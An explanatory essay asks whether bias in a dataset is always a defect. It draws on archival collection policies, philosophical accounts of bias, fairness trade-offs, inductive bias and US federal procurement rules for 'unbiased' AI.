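# Is Bias in a Dataset Always a Defect? What Archives and Museums Show About Deliberate Selection

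## What are a biased dataset and a collection policy?

Dataset bias is a systematic departure of a dataset from some standard, often the make-up of a population. By that standard, a set of portraits with four men to every woman is biased, whatever the collector's reason. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples, usually treat such a departure as a fault. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) call undesirable biases in data key drivers of discrimination by algorithms. They add that every recent standard and regulation on such discrimination, including the European Union's AI Act, mentions managing bias.

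Archivists, museum curators and librarians have been building large collections for much longer than dataset makers have. They decide what their institution is for, write down what it will collect, and turn the rest away. They rarely try to make a collection match the make-up of the world. Some researchers, among them Huang and Liem (2022), in *Social Inclusion in Curated Contexts*, think dataset makers should look at bias in much the same way.

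### How a model takes on the imbalances of its data

Training data are the examples from which a machine learning model learns. To build a model that sorts photographs of moles and other skin marks into benign and malignant, developers start with thousands of photographs already labeled with the correct answer. The model predicts a label for each photograph, and a training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the prediction closer to the correct label. After many rounds, the model does well on photographs like those in the training data.

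The developers care about photographs of the patients who will come to a clinic next year. These patients are the target population, the whole set of people, things or texts that the makers of a dataset want to learn about. A representative sample has the same make-up as the target population in the respects that matter. Suppose sex and age affect the diagnosis. If 55% of the clinic's patients are women and a third are over 70, the same is true of a representative sample.

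Now suppose that 95 of every 100 training photographs come from men. Training procedures are usually designed to reduce the average error over all the examples, which here is 0.95 times the error on men plus 0.05 times the error on women. Cutting the error on women by ten percentage points lowers the average by half a point, while cutting the error on men by a single point lowers it by almost a full point. Where one adjustment cannot serve both groups, the procedure will favour the one that helps men, although nobody wrote a preference for men into the program. The model also has very few examples of women to learn from.

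Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, ran this kind of experiment with real images. They started from a public archive of skin images, removed duplicates and repeat pictures of the same patient, and kept 35,884 lesions. From these they assembled training sets in seven mixtures, from all men through an even split to all women, and tested the models on sets with equal numbers of each sex. Models trained only or mostly on men diagnosed men better than women. A plain model trained mostly on women did about equally well on both sexes, and only an all-female training set gave women an advantage, which was smaller than the one men had with an all-male set.

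Raumanns and colleagues repeated each set-up only five times and ran no significance tests, so the pattern is suggestive and the size of the gaps uncertain. Sies and colleagues had earlier found an exception, a commercial skin-cancer system that showed no significant difference between the sexes although its training images came mostly from men. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that the training set, with more than 150,000 images, was large enough to make up for the imbalance. When they gave five age bands equal shares of their own training data, the models still did best on patients of 50 and under and worst on those over 80, perhaps because wrinkles and changes of pigment mask the signs of disease in older skin. Ceccon and colleagues, who reduced the number of people from disadvantaged groups in seven datasets, concluded that scarcity alone does less harm than their field assumes and that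 wrong labels can do more harm than scarcity.

The researchers in the skin experiment also made some departures on purpose. Benign lesions outnumber malignant ones about four to one in their source, but they put equal numbers of each in every training set. They made the test set half male and half female so they could compare the sexes. They write that predicting how the models would do in practice would require a test set with the proportions of the real population.

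That remark touches on an old ambiguity in the word "representative". Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, list several senses and find that two of them conflict. One is the miniature, a sample with every group in its true proportion, as in the clinic example above. The other is coverage, which they compare to Noah's Ark because the sample includes every relevant group, in whatever proportion. A balanced test set, for example, has good coverage but is a poor miniature. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) adds a sense from epidemiology, in which a sample is representative only to the extent that it helps answer the particular question at hand.

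*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is a miniature of a population whose distribution is unknown. *Predictive Representativity* argues that even a perfect miniature of one population guarantees nothing about another. Raumanns and colleagues ran into this problem when their models scored notably lower on smartphone photographs from Brazil than on the original images, which came from dermatoscopes, the magnifying instruments that skin specialists use.

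### What archives, museums and libraries keep

The Society of American Archivists' *What Are Archives?* describes archives as the permanently valuable records of people, businesses and governments, such as letters, accounts, minute books and photographs. The word also refers to the organisation that looks after the records and the building that holds them. Most records are never archived, since archivists "don't keep every record that comes their way".

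Archives are distinctive because their staff keep records in the context of their makers. The key idea is provenance, the origin of a record or object, including who made it, why, and whose hands it passed through. Archivists keep papers from different sources separate and try to preserve the order in which the makers kept them. The archivist Hilary Jenkinson articulated the idea of archival integrity, which derives from the principles of provenance and original order, according to the Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *archival integrity*. Context matters because a letter of complaint is different evidence when it is found in the complainant's own papers than when it is found in the files of the ministry that never answered it.

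Libraries mostly keep published works, of which other copies exist. As the Society of American Archivists' *What Are Archives and How Do They Differ from Libraries?* explains, a library can replace a worn-out book, but nobody can buy a second copy of a historic figure's handwritten diary. Museums keep objects, which their staff study and interpret for visitors. The International Council of Museums' *Museum Definition*, adopted in August 2022, says that a museum "researches, collects, conserves, interprets and exhibits tangible and intangible heritage", which includes customs and skills as well as objects. These categories overlap in practice. Archives also hold artworks and artefacts, and some of the best-known archives in the United States have "library" in their names.

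All of these institutions have to choose what to collect. Huang and Liem point out that public libraries have never had shelf space for all the books in the world, so they have always worked with collection policies.

### Mission statement, collection policy, appraisal

A mission statement is an institution's short public statement of what it exists to do and for whom. A collection policy sets out in writing what the institution will and will not collect, and why. According to the dictionary of the Society of American Archivists, archivists borrowed the idea from librarians and debated it through the 1970s and 1980s. They still use several names for it, including "collecting policy", "collection development policy" and "acquisition policy". Appraisal is the archivist's judgement of which records are worth keeping, whereas in the art trade the word refers to estimating what an object would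 sell for. The Society lists provenance, authenticity, completeness, physical condition and the cost of preservation among the factors an archivist may weigh.

An archive's mission statement, collection policy and appraisals move from the general to the particular. *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2020), which urges machine learning researchers to study how archivists collect, describes this sequence at the Hoover archives in California, based on interviews with archivists there. The mission statement sets the topics of concern. The collection policy turns these into instructions about what to collect, what to leave and where to look. Archivists then appraise a particular body of papers, asking whether it fits the mission, how rare it is, whether its provenance is authentic and what value it will have for later generations. Staff may discard more later, when they go through the papers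 folder by folder.

The mission of the Schlesinger Library at Harvard, for example, is "to document women's lives from the past and present for the future", as quoted by Jo and Gebru. Its mission statement also names the fields in which its holdings are strongest, from women's rights and health to work, family life and the history of cooking. The library is largely an archive, with more than three thousand archival collections. In *Inclusive Collection Development Doesn't Stop at the Statement* (2025), Shah and Murphy, two members of its staff, trace it to 1943, when it opened at Radcliffe College, then a women's college beside Harvard. The first collection was a gift of papers from the suffragist Maud Wood Park.

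The Schlesinger collection leaves out most men by design, so a researcher who used it to estimate what Americans in general thought about the Second World War would go badly wrong. Nobody faults the library for this, because it never set out to sample Americans in general, and its staff defend the omission. But the library fell short of the standard set by its own mission. Shah and Murphy write that in its earliest decades the material came from white, upper-class women of the Northeast, and the library now concedes in its collection strategy that its holdings have not adequately reflected the lives of all American women. The staff are trying to correct the absence of poor women. The current strategy includes a section on areas for growth and lists subjects such as working-class families and disability rights.

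### The claim that bias is not in itself a problem

Huang and Liem, of Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, wrote mainly about how museums have tried to serve a wider public, and they discuss bias as part of an argument against neutrality. They observe that developers of machine learning systems reuse the same large datasets so often that the datasets come to look free of values, although particular people with particular backgrounds made them. A developer who claims to be neutral loses the chance to notice and deal with the influence of those backgrounds. They also look at Dutch public libraries, whose governing law of 2015 lists independence, reliability, accessibility, pluriformity and authenticity as core values, but not neutrality.

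From this they conclude that bias is "not necessarily problematic per se" and that nobody can remove all of it. They add that archives and museums choose purposefully, according to their mission and a collection policy they set, and explicitly do not seek unbiased samples of the universe. For archives they rely on Jo and Gebru, who place the curated archive at the opposite end of a scale from the indiscriminate copying of web pages, and who recommend that datasets have mission statements too.

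The passage contains the claims that bias can be legitimate, that bias is unavoidable, and that an explicit policy is the right response to it. Each can be true or false regardless of the others.

Bias in a dataset can be legitimate if the dataset departs from a standard for a good reason and does no wrong by it. The equal numbers of benign and malignant lesions in the skin experiment seem to meet this condition, as does the absence of men from the Schlesinger Library. But if bias is "not necessarily problematic", it could still be a defect in many other datasets, and the training sets that served men better than women may be among them. The claim is useful only with a way to tell defensible departures from the others.

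The claim that bias is unavoidable is about what collectors can achieve, and a single dataset that met every reasonable standard would refute it. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that bias is legitimate. Measurement errors are also unavoidable, and engineers still work to reduce them. Bias can likewise be large or small, and the amount matters to the woman whose melanoma the program misses.

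The case for an explicit collection policy needs its own evidence, because someone could accept that bias is sometimes legitimate and never wholly absent, yet prefer a different remedy, such as gathering more data from neglected groups or weighting (counting some examples more than others to correct for a known imbalance). A policy is also useful only if it changes what people collect, and staff may ignore it and accept whatever donors offer. Jo and Gebru acknowledge that many machine learning datasets exist to help large models reach high accuracy on defined tasks, whereas curated archives aim to preserve memory and to educate. A visitor to the Schlesinger reading room can find out whose papers are in a box, but the user of a model usually sees only its answers and has no comparable way to learn which examples shaped them.

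## Does calling a dataset biased always mean something is wrong with it?

In everyday English, calling a referee biased is a criticism. Statisticians call an estimate biased if it is too high or too low on average, and they sometimes choose a biased estimate on purpose. Machine learning has inherited both uses, so a researcher who calls a dataset biased may mean that it harms somebody, or only that its proportions differ from those of some population. Huang and Liem's remark that bias is not necessarily a problem is almost obviously true if bias means a difference in proportions, but a bold claim if it means harm.

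### Deviation from a standard

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) try to separate describing something as biased from criticising it. They complain that public debate has applied the term "algorithmic bias" to so many different problems that it has little coherent content left. They propose returning to an older, neutral meaning, in which bias "simply refers to deviation from a standard". Bias is statistical when an estimate deviates from the true value in a population, and moral when a judgement deviates from a moral norm. Deviations from laws and from social customs are further kinds of bias.

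On this account the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Danks and London cite figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in which women were 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Women are about half of the population, so both professions are statistically biased, speech pathology slightly more so. Yet Danks and London suggest that the shortage of women in aerospace may be more worrying. Women have faced a history of discrimination at work and men have not, so a shortage of women is better evidence of unfairness than a shortage of men. They leave open the possibility that something unfair keeps men out of speech pathology. To find out, a researcher would need a well-defined moral standard and more facts than a headcount contains.

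Anyone who builds a dataset faces the same choice of standard. Suppose a company wants 1,000 photographs of aerospace engineers. A set with 78 women would match the profession, while a set with 500 would match the population. Critics could truthfully call either set biased, so the company would learn nothing from the word unless the critics also named their standard.

The intended use often determines which standard applies. Danks and London imagine a self-driving car that has learned to drive only from recordings made in Pittsburgh. The recordings may be an unbiased sample of Pittsburgh traffic. But if the car will be sold throughout the United States, the same recordings are biased, because the car will have learned local driving customs that don't hold elsewhere.

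Danks and London distinguish this case from transfer context bias, which arises when somebody uses a system outside the setting its makers had in mind. A self-driving car built for American roads would drive dangerously in the United Kingdom, where people keep to the left. In their view, that would be inappropriate use of the car. But if its makers had intended it for the whole world, the fault would lie in the training data, even though the recordings were the same. Danks and London admit that the distinction is subtle. It is also hard to apply because, as they point out, makers often don't state what a system is for. Without a stated purpose, nobody can say whether the dataset is faulty or the user has misapplied it.

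### Biased data on purpose

Danks and London also think developers should sometimes seek out statistical bias. They describe a program that helps decide who gets healthcare. Its decisions will change the population it serves, and if care is now distributed unjustly, a program that accurately reproduces that distribution will help preserve it. The developers might therefore train the program on data that show the distribution they want. Those data would be statistically biased so that the program's decisions could avoid moral bias.

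Suppose that people in a region's poorest districts are 30% of those who need a kidney specialist but only 10% of those who have seen one, because the clinics are far away. A program that learns from past referrals will rate residents of those districts as unlikely patients and send the appointments elsewhere. Next year's records will then show the same gap, or a wider one. The developers could instead assemble training data in which the poorest districts supply 30% of the referrals. This dataset would be wrong as a record of what happened, but better by the standard of equal care for equal need.

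A manager who used the corrected program to predict how many patients would turn up at each clinic next month would put staff in the wrong places. To make the correction, the developers also need to know that the true figure is 30%, which they can't get from the referral records, and someone has to decide that need is the right standard. Danks and London accept that such questions concern values and that no technique can fully answer them. Their example is hypothetical, so it shows that developers could have a good reason to use biased data, but not how often they do.

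Deliberate bias is less contentious when the makers of a dataset know exactly how their sampling went wrong. They can then build an opposite bias into the algorithm, for example by weighting, so that the system as a whole is statistically unbiased even though its parts are not. This bias is meant to improve accuracy, and nobody has to settle a moral question before using it.

### The biased referee and the biased coin

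In *Bias* (2022), the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly describes an objectionable bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. The departure must be systematic, so a referee who makes wrong calls at random is bad at the job but not biased. The norm must also be genuine, meaning that it has a real claim on people. If a league told its referees to favour the home team, a fair referee would regularly break that rule without being biased.

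The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson thinks this account explains a good deal about how people argue. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson 2024) argues that accusers hold others to the norms they themselves think are correct, so people with different norms will find bias in each other. The account also explains why people seldom find bias in themselves, since they compare their conduct with norms they already hold, and it mostly fits. This is awkward for anyone who selects material for a dataset. A collector who asks herself honestly whether her selection is fair will probably conclude that it is, because she is judging it by the norms she used to make it.

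People also speak of biased coins, however. Antony (2022) explains that a coin bent into a slightly concave shape will land more often with the concave side up, and that there is nothing inherently wrong with such a coin. Kelly treats this as a second, non-pejorative sense of "biased". The coin merely breaks a symmetry, because one face comes up more often than the other.

Symmetry also matters in the pejorative cases, since typical objectionable biases break a norm of treating like cases alike, as when a college turns away one of two equally qualified applicants because of race. But Kelly denies that like cases must always get like treatment. His example, as Johnson reports it, is Buridan's ass, the donkey of philosophical legend that starves between two identical bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. A donkey that always took the left-hand bale would break the symmetry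 and survive. An archivist with shelf space for only one of two equally valuable collections faces a similar choice.

Kelly goes further and holds that morality and rationality sometimes require people to be biased. In a talk, *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, he says that rationality can require bias even in the pejorative sense. A review of the book in Public Discourse (2023) illustrates the moral case with a woman at a swimming pool who decides impartially what to do, although she has a special obligation to one of the children. Most people would find her callous. If she were the lifeguard, hired to protect everyone equally, they would think the same choice only tragic. Institutions also have different duties. A census office owes every resident the same attention, whereas a women's library has taken on a special duty towards some people's papers.

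### Does the neutral sense exist?

In *Comments on Kelly*, Berker (2025) doubts that the word has any neutral sense at all. He thinks Kelly's distinction between the pejorative and non-pejorative senses fails in both of the places where Kelly most needs it. Kelly uses it to defend the norm account against apparent counterexamples, and to reply to sceptics about the external world, where he concedes that we are biased against their hypotheses. In his response, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), Kelly resists the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse.

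Statistical usage seems at first to favour Kelly. Suppose a statistician estimates a small town's unemployment rate from a few dozen interviews. The plain estimate is right on average but typically varies by about 4 percentage points depending on who answers. Pulling it towards the national rate might reduce that variation to 2 points but make the estimate, on average, 1 point too low. The expected squared error of an estimate is the square of its bias plus its variance, so it falls from 0² + 4² = 16 to 1² + 2² = 5. By this measure the biased estimate is much better, and a statistician could reasonably choose it.

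Still, the bias in that estimate is a drawback. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, point out that its benefit is only instrumental, since a method with equally low variance and less bias would generally be preferable if one became available. The statistician's bias is therefore a defect that brings a larger gain, while the bent coin's bias is a defect only if someone wants a fair toss. Both are called harmless bias, and they are easy to confuse. When the makers of a dataset defend a bias, it helps to ask whether they mean that it is not a defect or that its benefits outweigh the defect.

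Outside statistics, people who call something biased are usually demanding that something be done about it. *Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* (*Bioethics*, 2025) argues that, in policy and advocacy, someone who calls an algorithm biased is telling others to correct it, compensate its victims or restrict its use. The article objects that the dominant accounts of bias presuppose contested egalitarian views about justice, and concludes that it is wrong to impose them on people who reasonably disagree. That conclusion is open to dispute, since few moral demands would survive if reasonable disagreement were enough to defeat them. But the article's description of what people mean by calling an algorithm biased seems right, and it lends Berker some support.

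If Berker is right, the sentence "bias is not necessarily problematic" is false, or at best misleading. Danks and London's observations would still hold. The Pittsburgh recordings differ from American traffic in general but work well in Pittsburgh, and developers can have good reasons to train a healthcare program on data that misdescribe the present. We would need another word, such as "skew", for a departure that nobody has yet shown to be wrong.

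A researcher who uses the neutral sense counts who is represented, reports a bias, and then has to ask whether it is a bad one. A researcher who follows Berker reports a skew and may call it a bias only after showing that it violates some norm. The difference could matter a great deal if a rule ordered institutions to remove all bias from their collections. On the neutral reading, the Schlesinger Library would have to collect the papers of men. On the pejorative reading, it could carry on as before, but so could any institution that persuaded itself that its own skew violated no norm.

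### A definition that covers too much

Waters and Honenberger, who work on machine learning at Morgan State University, agree with Danks and London's main point that many biases are benign, but they think defining bias as deviation from a standard is too broad. Under that definition, every crime is a bias because it deviates from the standard of legal behaviour. An athlete who falls short of the standard at a team tryout has also given a biased performance, even if only 2% of those who tried out made the team.

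Kelly's requirement that the departure be systematic still includes cases that we wouldn't ordinarily call bias. A habitual pickpocket breaks the law systematically and isn't biased on that account, although one who robbed only foreigners might be. Kelly himself discusses people who always make the same mistake in long division or always mispronounce the same word. According to a critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he replies that he is offering a sharpened version of the concept, which may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases. The reviewer thinks the difference is too large to be marginal.

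Waters and Honenberger instead borrow Kelly's idea of symmetry and define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". This handles the pickpockets well, since only the one who singles out foreigners treats similar victims differently, but someone still has to judge which comparison is relevant. The reviewer of Kelly's book imagines a basketball referee who, whenever a defender illegally steps into an attacker's path, wrongly calls the foul on the attacker. He does this to both teams equally, and the reviewer considers him incompetent but not biased. That is right if the relevant comparison is between the teams, but if it is between attackers and defenders, he favours defenders in every such collision. Similarly, an archive of skin images could have equal numbers of men and women but very few people over 80, and whether it is lopsided depends on which comparison matters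 for the diagnosis.

The new definition is also generous in its own way, because Waters and Honenberger are willing to call any asymmetry a bias of some kind. They therefore need a separate account of when a bias is unacceptable, and they give three grounds:

- An error bias makes part of a system less accurate about something it is supposed to represent, as the Pittsburgh recordings would be about the whole country.
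- An unfair inequality bias gives some people or groups less than their fair share of a resource, which may be money, care or simply attention.
- A process bias departs from a valid ideal of how to reason or proceed, such as the rules of logic or probability.

In an earlier version of their paper, Waters and Honenberger (2024) presented error, inequality and process as the main classes of bias. In the published version, they treat these as reasons for objecting to a bias. This is an improvement because a harmless bias no longer has to be classed as something like "error".

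A dataset can be faulty for more than one reason. Waters and Honenberger describe a model of consumer preferences whose training data are so unbalanced that they misrepresent how women behave. The misrepresentation is an error, and the resulting gap in accuracy between men and women is also unfair. They also imagine a food charity whose rules rank requests by severity of need and then by distance. If its staff put requests from certain places at the bottom of the list however severe the need, they break the charity's stated procedure and arguably treat people unfairly.

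An accurate procedure can also be unfair. Johnson imagines an evaluator who admits students to a mathematics programme on standardised test scores alone and never learns their sex. If women score lower because they have had less access to test preparation, one could argue that the procedure is still biased against them, even if the scores are accurate and the evaluator treats equal scores equally. In a similar dispute in experimental psychology, Cesario argued that people who act on stereotypes in an experiment may be making no error, since a reasoner who weighs probabilities might do the same. Seppälä (2022) replied that psychologists may still have an ethical reason to call the decisions biased and erroneous, because the decisions reflect illegal and morally condemnable discrimination. A dataset that matches its target population perfectly may therefore be free of error but still unfair.

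Waters and Honenberger don't claim that their three grounds are decisive. Some inaccuracy is inevitable, and other benefits may offset it. Alluding to the philosopher John Rawls, they suggest that even an unfair inequality may be acceptable if the worst-off people also gain from the system and no fairer system is feasible.

### From some biases to this one

The argument for the neutral sense shows that some biases are harmless and a few are useful, but it doesn't show that any particular bias is harmless or useful. Suppose a critic tells the developers of a skin-cancer program that their images are biased because few of them show women. The developers reply that bias is only deviation from a standard and that every dataset deviates from some standard. This may be true, but the critic was using the word in its pejorative sense, and the developers have answered in the neutral one without addressing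 whether the program misses more cancers in women.

Critics can make the opposite mistake by concluding that something is wrong simply because women make up less than half of a dataset. Danks and London's example of two professions shows why the count alone does not establish this. A figure of 7.8% is a good reason to look for discrimination, but it is not proof of it.

Several philosophers have noticed that a neutral definition of bias doesn't tell us which biases are bad. Holroyd (2014), in *The ‘Bias’ in Implicit Bias*, wanted to characterise the unconscious associations that do damage, and set aside a definition by Antony because it would count some biases as helpful. Johnson, who prefers a neutral account, agrees that it needs an additional theory to tell the good biases from the bad. The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* describes how, without a formal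 theory of bias in machine learning, optimists find some contrived reason why an algorithm isn't really biased, while pessimists insist on measures of fairness that contradict one another.

Danks and London call the bare accusation of bias "uninformative" because it leaves out the nature, source and size of the deviation and whether anyone should object to it. A defence that leaves these out is equally uninformative. Waters and Honenberger ask anyone who alleges bias to name the symmetry that the system breaks and to say whether breaking it is desirable in that context, and why. For a dataset, this means asking by what standard it is biased, for what use, and whom the bias harms.

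The standard has to come first because bias can only be measured against one. Judged by its own mission, the Schlesinger Library falls short by lacking poor women, but not by lacking men. Naming the standard also makes moral disagreements clearer. A critic who thinks photographs of engineers should be half women and a developer who thinks they should match the profession can at least see that they disagree about what the photographs are for.

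The same bias can be a defect in one use of a dataset and not in another, as with the Pittsburgh recordings. Finding out how often mismatches between data and use cause harm in machine learning, and how severe that harm is, requires measurement, not just a definition of bias.

The question of who is harmed is the easiest to leave out, because the people who choose the standard are often not the ones it harms. Danks and London discuss a self-driving car that puts its passengers' safety ahead of everyone else's. They allow that this bias might be justified if people would not trust such cars without it, since the cars could reduce road deaths. Pedestrians would bear the added risk, though they have no say in which car a stranger buys. The same problem arises with training data, because patients whom a diagnostic program serves badly usually had no say in which images its developers collected.

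## Could any dataset be free of bias?

Huang and Liem hold that nobody can remove all the bias from a dataset. The usual arguments for this view vary in quality. Some show that every dataset involves choices, or that the information collectors receive is already distorted. One, from learning theory, relies on a different sense of "bias."

### Someone must choose the population and the categories

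Anyone gathering a sample must first decide which population it should represent and how to classify the people in it. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 86.4% of American construction labourers in 2025 were White and 55.2% were Hispanic or Latino. The bureau counts race and Hispanic ethnicity separately, so many labourers appear in both figures. A photographer who wants 100 pictures of labourers to match the profession must decide whether a picture can count twice and, if not, how to classify someone who is both White and Hispanic.

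It is not always clear whether to sort people into groups at all. Jo and Gebru point out that developers of a melanoma detector need to group people by traits such as skin type to check that it works for everyone. But in December 1941, after the attack on Pearl Harbor, *LIFE* magazine printed annotated photographs that purported to show readers how to tell Japanese faces from Chinese ones. Jo and Gebru think it is important to describe people as they would describe themselves, but add that a record of discrimination may need the category that others see, presumably because a landlord who turns a tenant away acts on what he perceives.

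Even a rule that looks neutral can select people unevenly by race. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) gives the example of alphabetical order. In the 2000 US census, 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. A collector who worked through an alphabetical list of volunteers and ran out of money after W would unintentionally lose Asian and Pacific Islander volunteers at about nine times the rate of white ones.

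These choices are unavoidable, but they don't make every dataset biased. If the target population is everyone who has served as president of the United States, a complete list of those people is an unbiased sample. A critic can always propose a different population, though, and the dataset may well be biased by that standard. This is what we should expect if bias is deviation from a standard, as Danks and London define it.

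### The world reaches collectors already filtered

The complete list of US presidents contains no women. Jo and Gebru would call this historical bias, which is inequality in society that the data accurately reflect. They cite a study of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program uses to represent each word based on the words that appear near it. Embeddings computed from historical books and other American texts reproduced old stereotypes of Asians. Scanning the texts more carefully would not have removed the stereotypes, because they were in the texts themselves.

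In representational bias, by contrast, the record differs from the world. Jo and Gebru write that women in the United Arab Emirates face a social stigma against photographing their faces, so a collector will find fewer pictures of them than their numbers suggest. At the end of the Second World War, Gestapo officers burned records of their organisation and its procedures to avoid prosecution, so the surviving files presumably make the Gestapo look less guilty than it was.

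A collector could reduce the gap in the Emirates by seeking out women and asking for their pictures. But some would refuse, and a collector who took the pictures anyway would improve the sample but act unethically. The burned files cannot be recovered. Historians can turn to other evidence, such as the testimony of people the Gestapo arrested, but that evidence also has gaps. Both cases support the claim that some bias is unavoidable, although in the Emirates the obstacle is partly ethical.

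The same dataset can be complete for one purpose and selective for another. Stinson describes police databases that contain everyone convicted of a crime. But police officers choose whom to stop and suspect, and judges decide whose testimony to believe, so the people convicted are not a random sample of the people who commit crimes. The database is a full record for studying the courts but a selective one for studying where crime happens, and adding more convictions won't make it less selective.

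The claim that every dataset is biased holds for a great many datasets about people, because societies are unequal and some people leave more records than others. It is weaker for datasets about other things. A catalogue of galaxies has little historical bias, but it does have representational bias, because telescopes miss faint galaxies. A table of the known chemical elements and their atomic numbers has neither. So the claim is too strong, but these exceptions don't help anyone collecting portraits, medical records or text.

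### A thousand photographs of nurses

The company that wanted photographs of aerospace engineers had to choose between matching the profession and matching the population. Suppose it now wants 1,000 photographs of American nurses. Women are about 87% of registered nurses, so matching the profession calls for 870 women, while matching the population calls for 500. The company might instead aim for an ideal, such as 700 women, to show boys that nursing is open to them. Each figure has a reasonable defence, but the set can match only one, and a compromise at their average of 690 would miss all three. Someone could also argue for 470 to match the whole workforce, which was about 47% female in 2024 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

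The standards conflict only when a profession's make-up differs from the population's. Women were 51.8% of American school bus drivers in 2025, so a set with 518 women would match the profession and come close to matching the population. But 27.1% of the same drivers were Black or African American, about twice the share in the population, so the standards still conflict on race. For some jobs, the bureau's table doesn't give percentages at all, including those of about 40,000 air traffic controllers and about 9,000 wind turbine technicians.

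Measures of fairness can conflict in the same way, here because of arithmetic. Suppose 50 of 100 patients in one district have a disease, and 20 of 100 in another. In both districts, a test catches 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy. In the first district it flags 40 sick people and 5 healthy ones, so a positive result is right eight times out of nine. In the second it flags 16 sick people and 8 healthy ones, so a positive result is right two times out of three. The test has the same error rates in both districts, but a positive result is less reliable in the second, and a smaller share of people are flagged there (24% against 45%). Even a perfect test would flag 50 people in the first district and 20 in the second.

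Waters and Honenberger note that no system can satisfy all three of these measures except in a narrow set of circumstances. Since nobody can be expected to do the impossible, they conclude that developers should choose deliberately among them. They suggest equal shares for cases like emergency payments to all citizens, and equal error rates for decisions on whether to release a defendant before trial.

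This seems to me the best argument that bias is unavoidable, because it holds however well the data is collected. A company with unlimited money and access to every nurse in the country still could not build a dataset that satisfied everyone.

### Inductive bias is something else

No program can learn from data alone. In a 1980 paper that Waters and Honenberger discuss, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell used "bias" to mean "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the training examples. Researchers now call this inductive bias.

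A small example shows why a learner needs bias. Suppose a program judges skin marks by three yes-or-no features: a ragged edge, more than one colour, and a width above some limit. These allow 2³ = 8 kinds of mark. The developers have diagnoses for five kinds and have never seen the other three. A rule that covers every kind must label each unseen one benign or malignant, so 2³ = 8 different rules agree with all the diagnoses. For any unseen kind, four of these rules give "malignant" and four give "benign", so the diagnoses can't determine which label is right. The program needs some other basis for choosing, and Mitchell's list of possible ones includes factual knowledge of the subject and a preference for simple rules.

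In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others proved related general results, known as the no-free-lunch theorems. Roughly, if every possible rule is equally likely to be the true one, all learning methods do equally well on average on cases they haven't seen. In the example, any method gets an average of one and a half of the three unseen kinds right across the eight rules, no better than tossing a coin.

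Learning requires inductive bias, but that does not excuse bias in a dataset. People who dismiss concerns about skewed data because all learning is biased are using the word in two senses. Inductive bias is an assumption that the learner brings to the data, whereas dataset bias is a departure of the data from some standard. If developers photographed a perfectly representative sample of their clinic's patients, their program would still need an assumption to generalize beyond those patients. A program with excellent assumptions could still have learned from images in which 95 of 100 patients were men.

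Even if the two were the same thing, the argument would be weak because, as Waters and Honenberger point out, needing some bias doesn't make every bias acceptable. Of the eight rules, one is right about all three unseen kinds of mark and another is wrong about all three, yet both reflect a "bias" in Mitchell's sense. If the developers choose a rule because they know a lot about skin, their choice may be unbiased by the ordinary standards of reasoning.

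A program trained on few examples from women must rely more on assumptions when it assesses women's skin, for instance that a melanoma looks the same in both sexes. The shortage may do little damage if that assumption is true, but if it is false, there are few examples to correct it, so the skew deserves a closer look.

### Can a language model be politically neutral?

Governments have recently begun to require freedom from bias in contracts. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models, the programs behind chatbots, that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan and bars developers from deliberately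 building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order's leading example of bias is a model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers, Vikings and the Pope when users asked for pictures. That is a historical error, even if no model can be fully neutral. The second principle, neutrality, is harder to apply. The only ideology the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), in which it includes unconscious bias and systemic racism. But psychologists study unconscious bias empirically. Output that dismissed the idea as dogma might satisfy one reading of neutrality while violating the principle of truth-seeking.

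Officials have softened the order as they applied it. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance the White House budget office issued that December, restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". It requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report bad answers, and a card summarising the model, the system or the data. Since OMB accepts any one of these cards, a vendor could comply without describing its training data. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as paired questions on political topics. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objects that this lets vendors evaluate themselves.

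The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, then tried to write the principles into a standard contract clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that a coalition of contractors replied that those who supply somebody else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the version that took effect in October 2026 mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards factual and objective answers, although the government may still test models for bias and suspend their use at any time. The Pentagon issued stricter guidance the same month. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026)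 describes a memo that requires compliance with the White House directives and supplies sample contract language, which buyers can adapt to the risk of each purchase.

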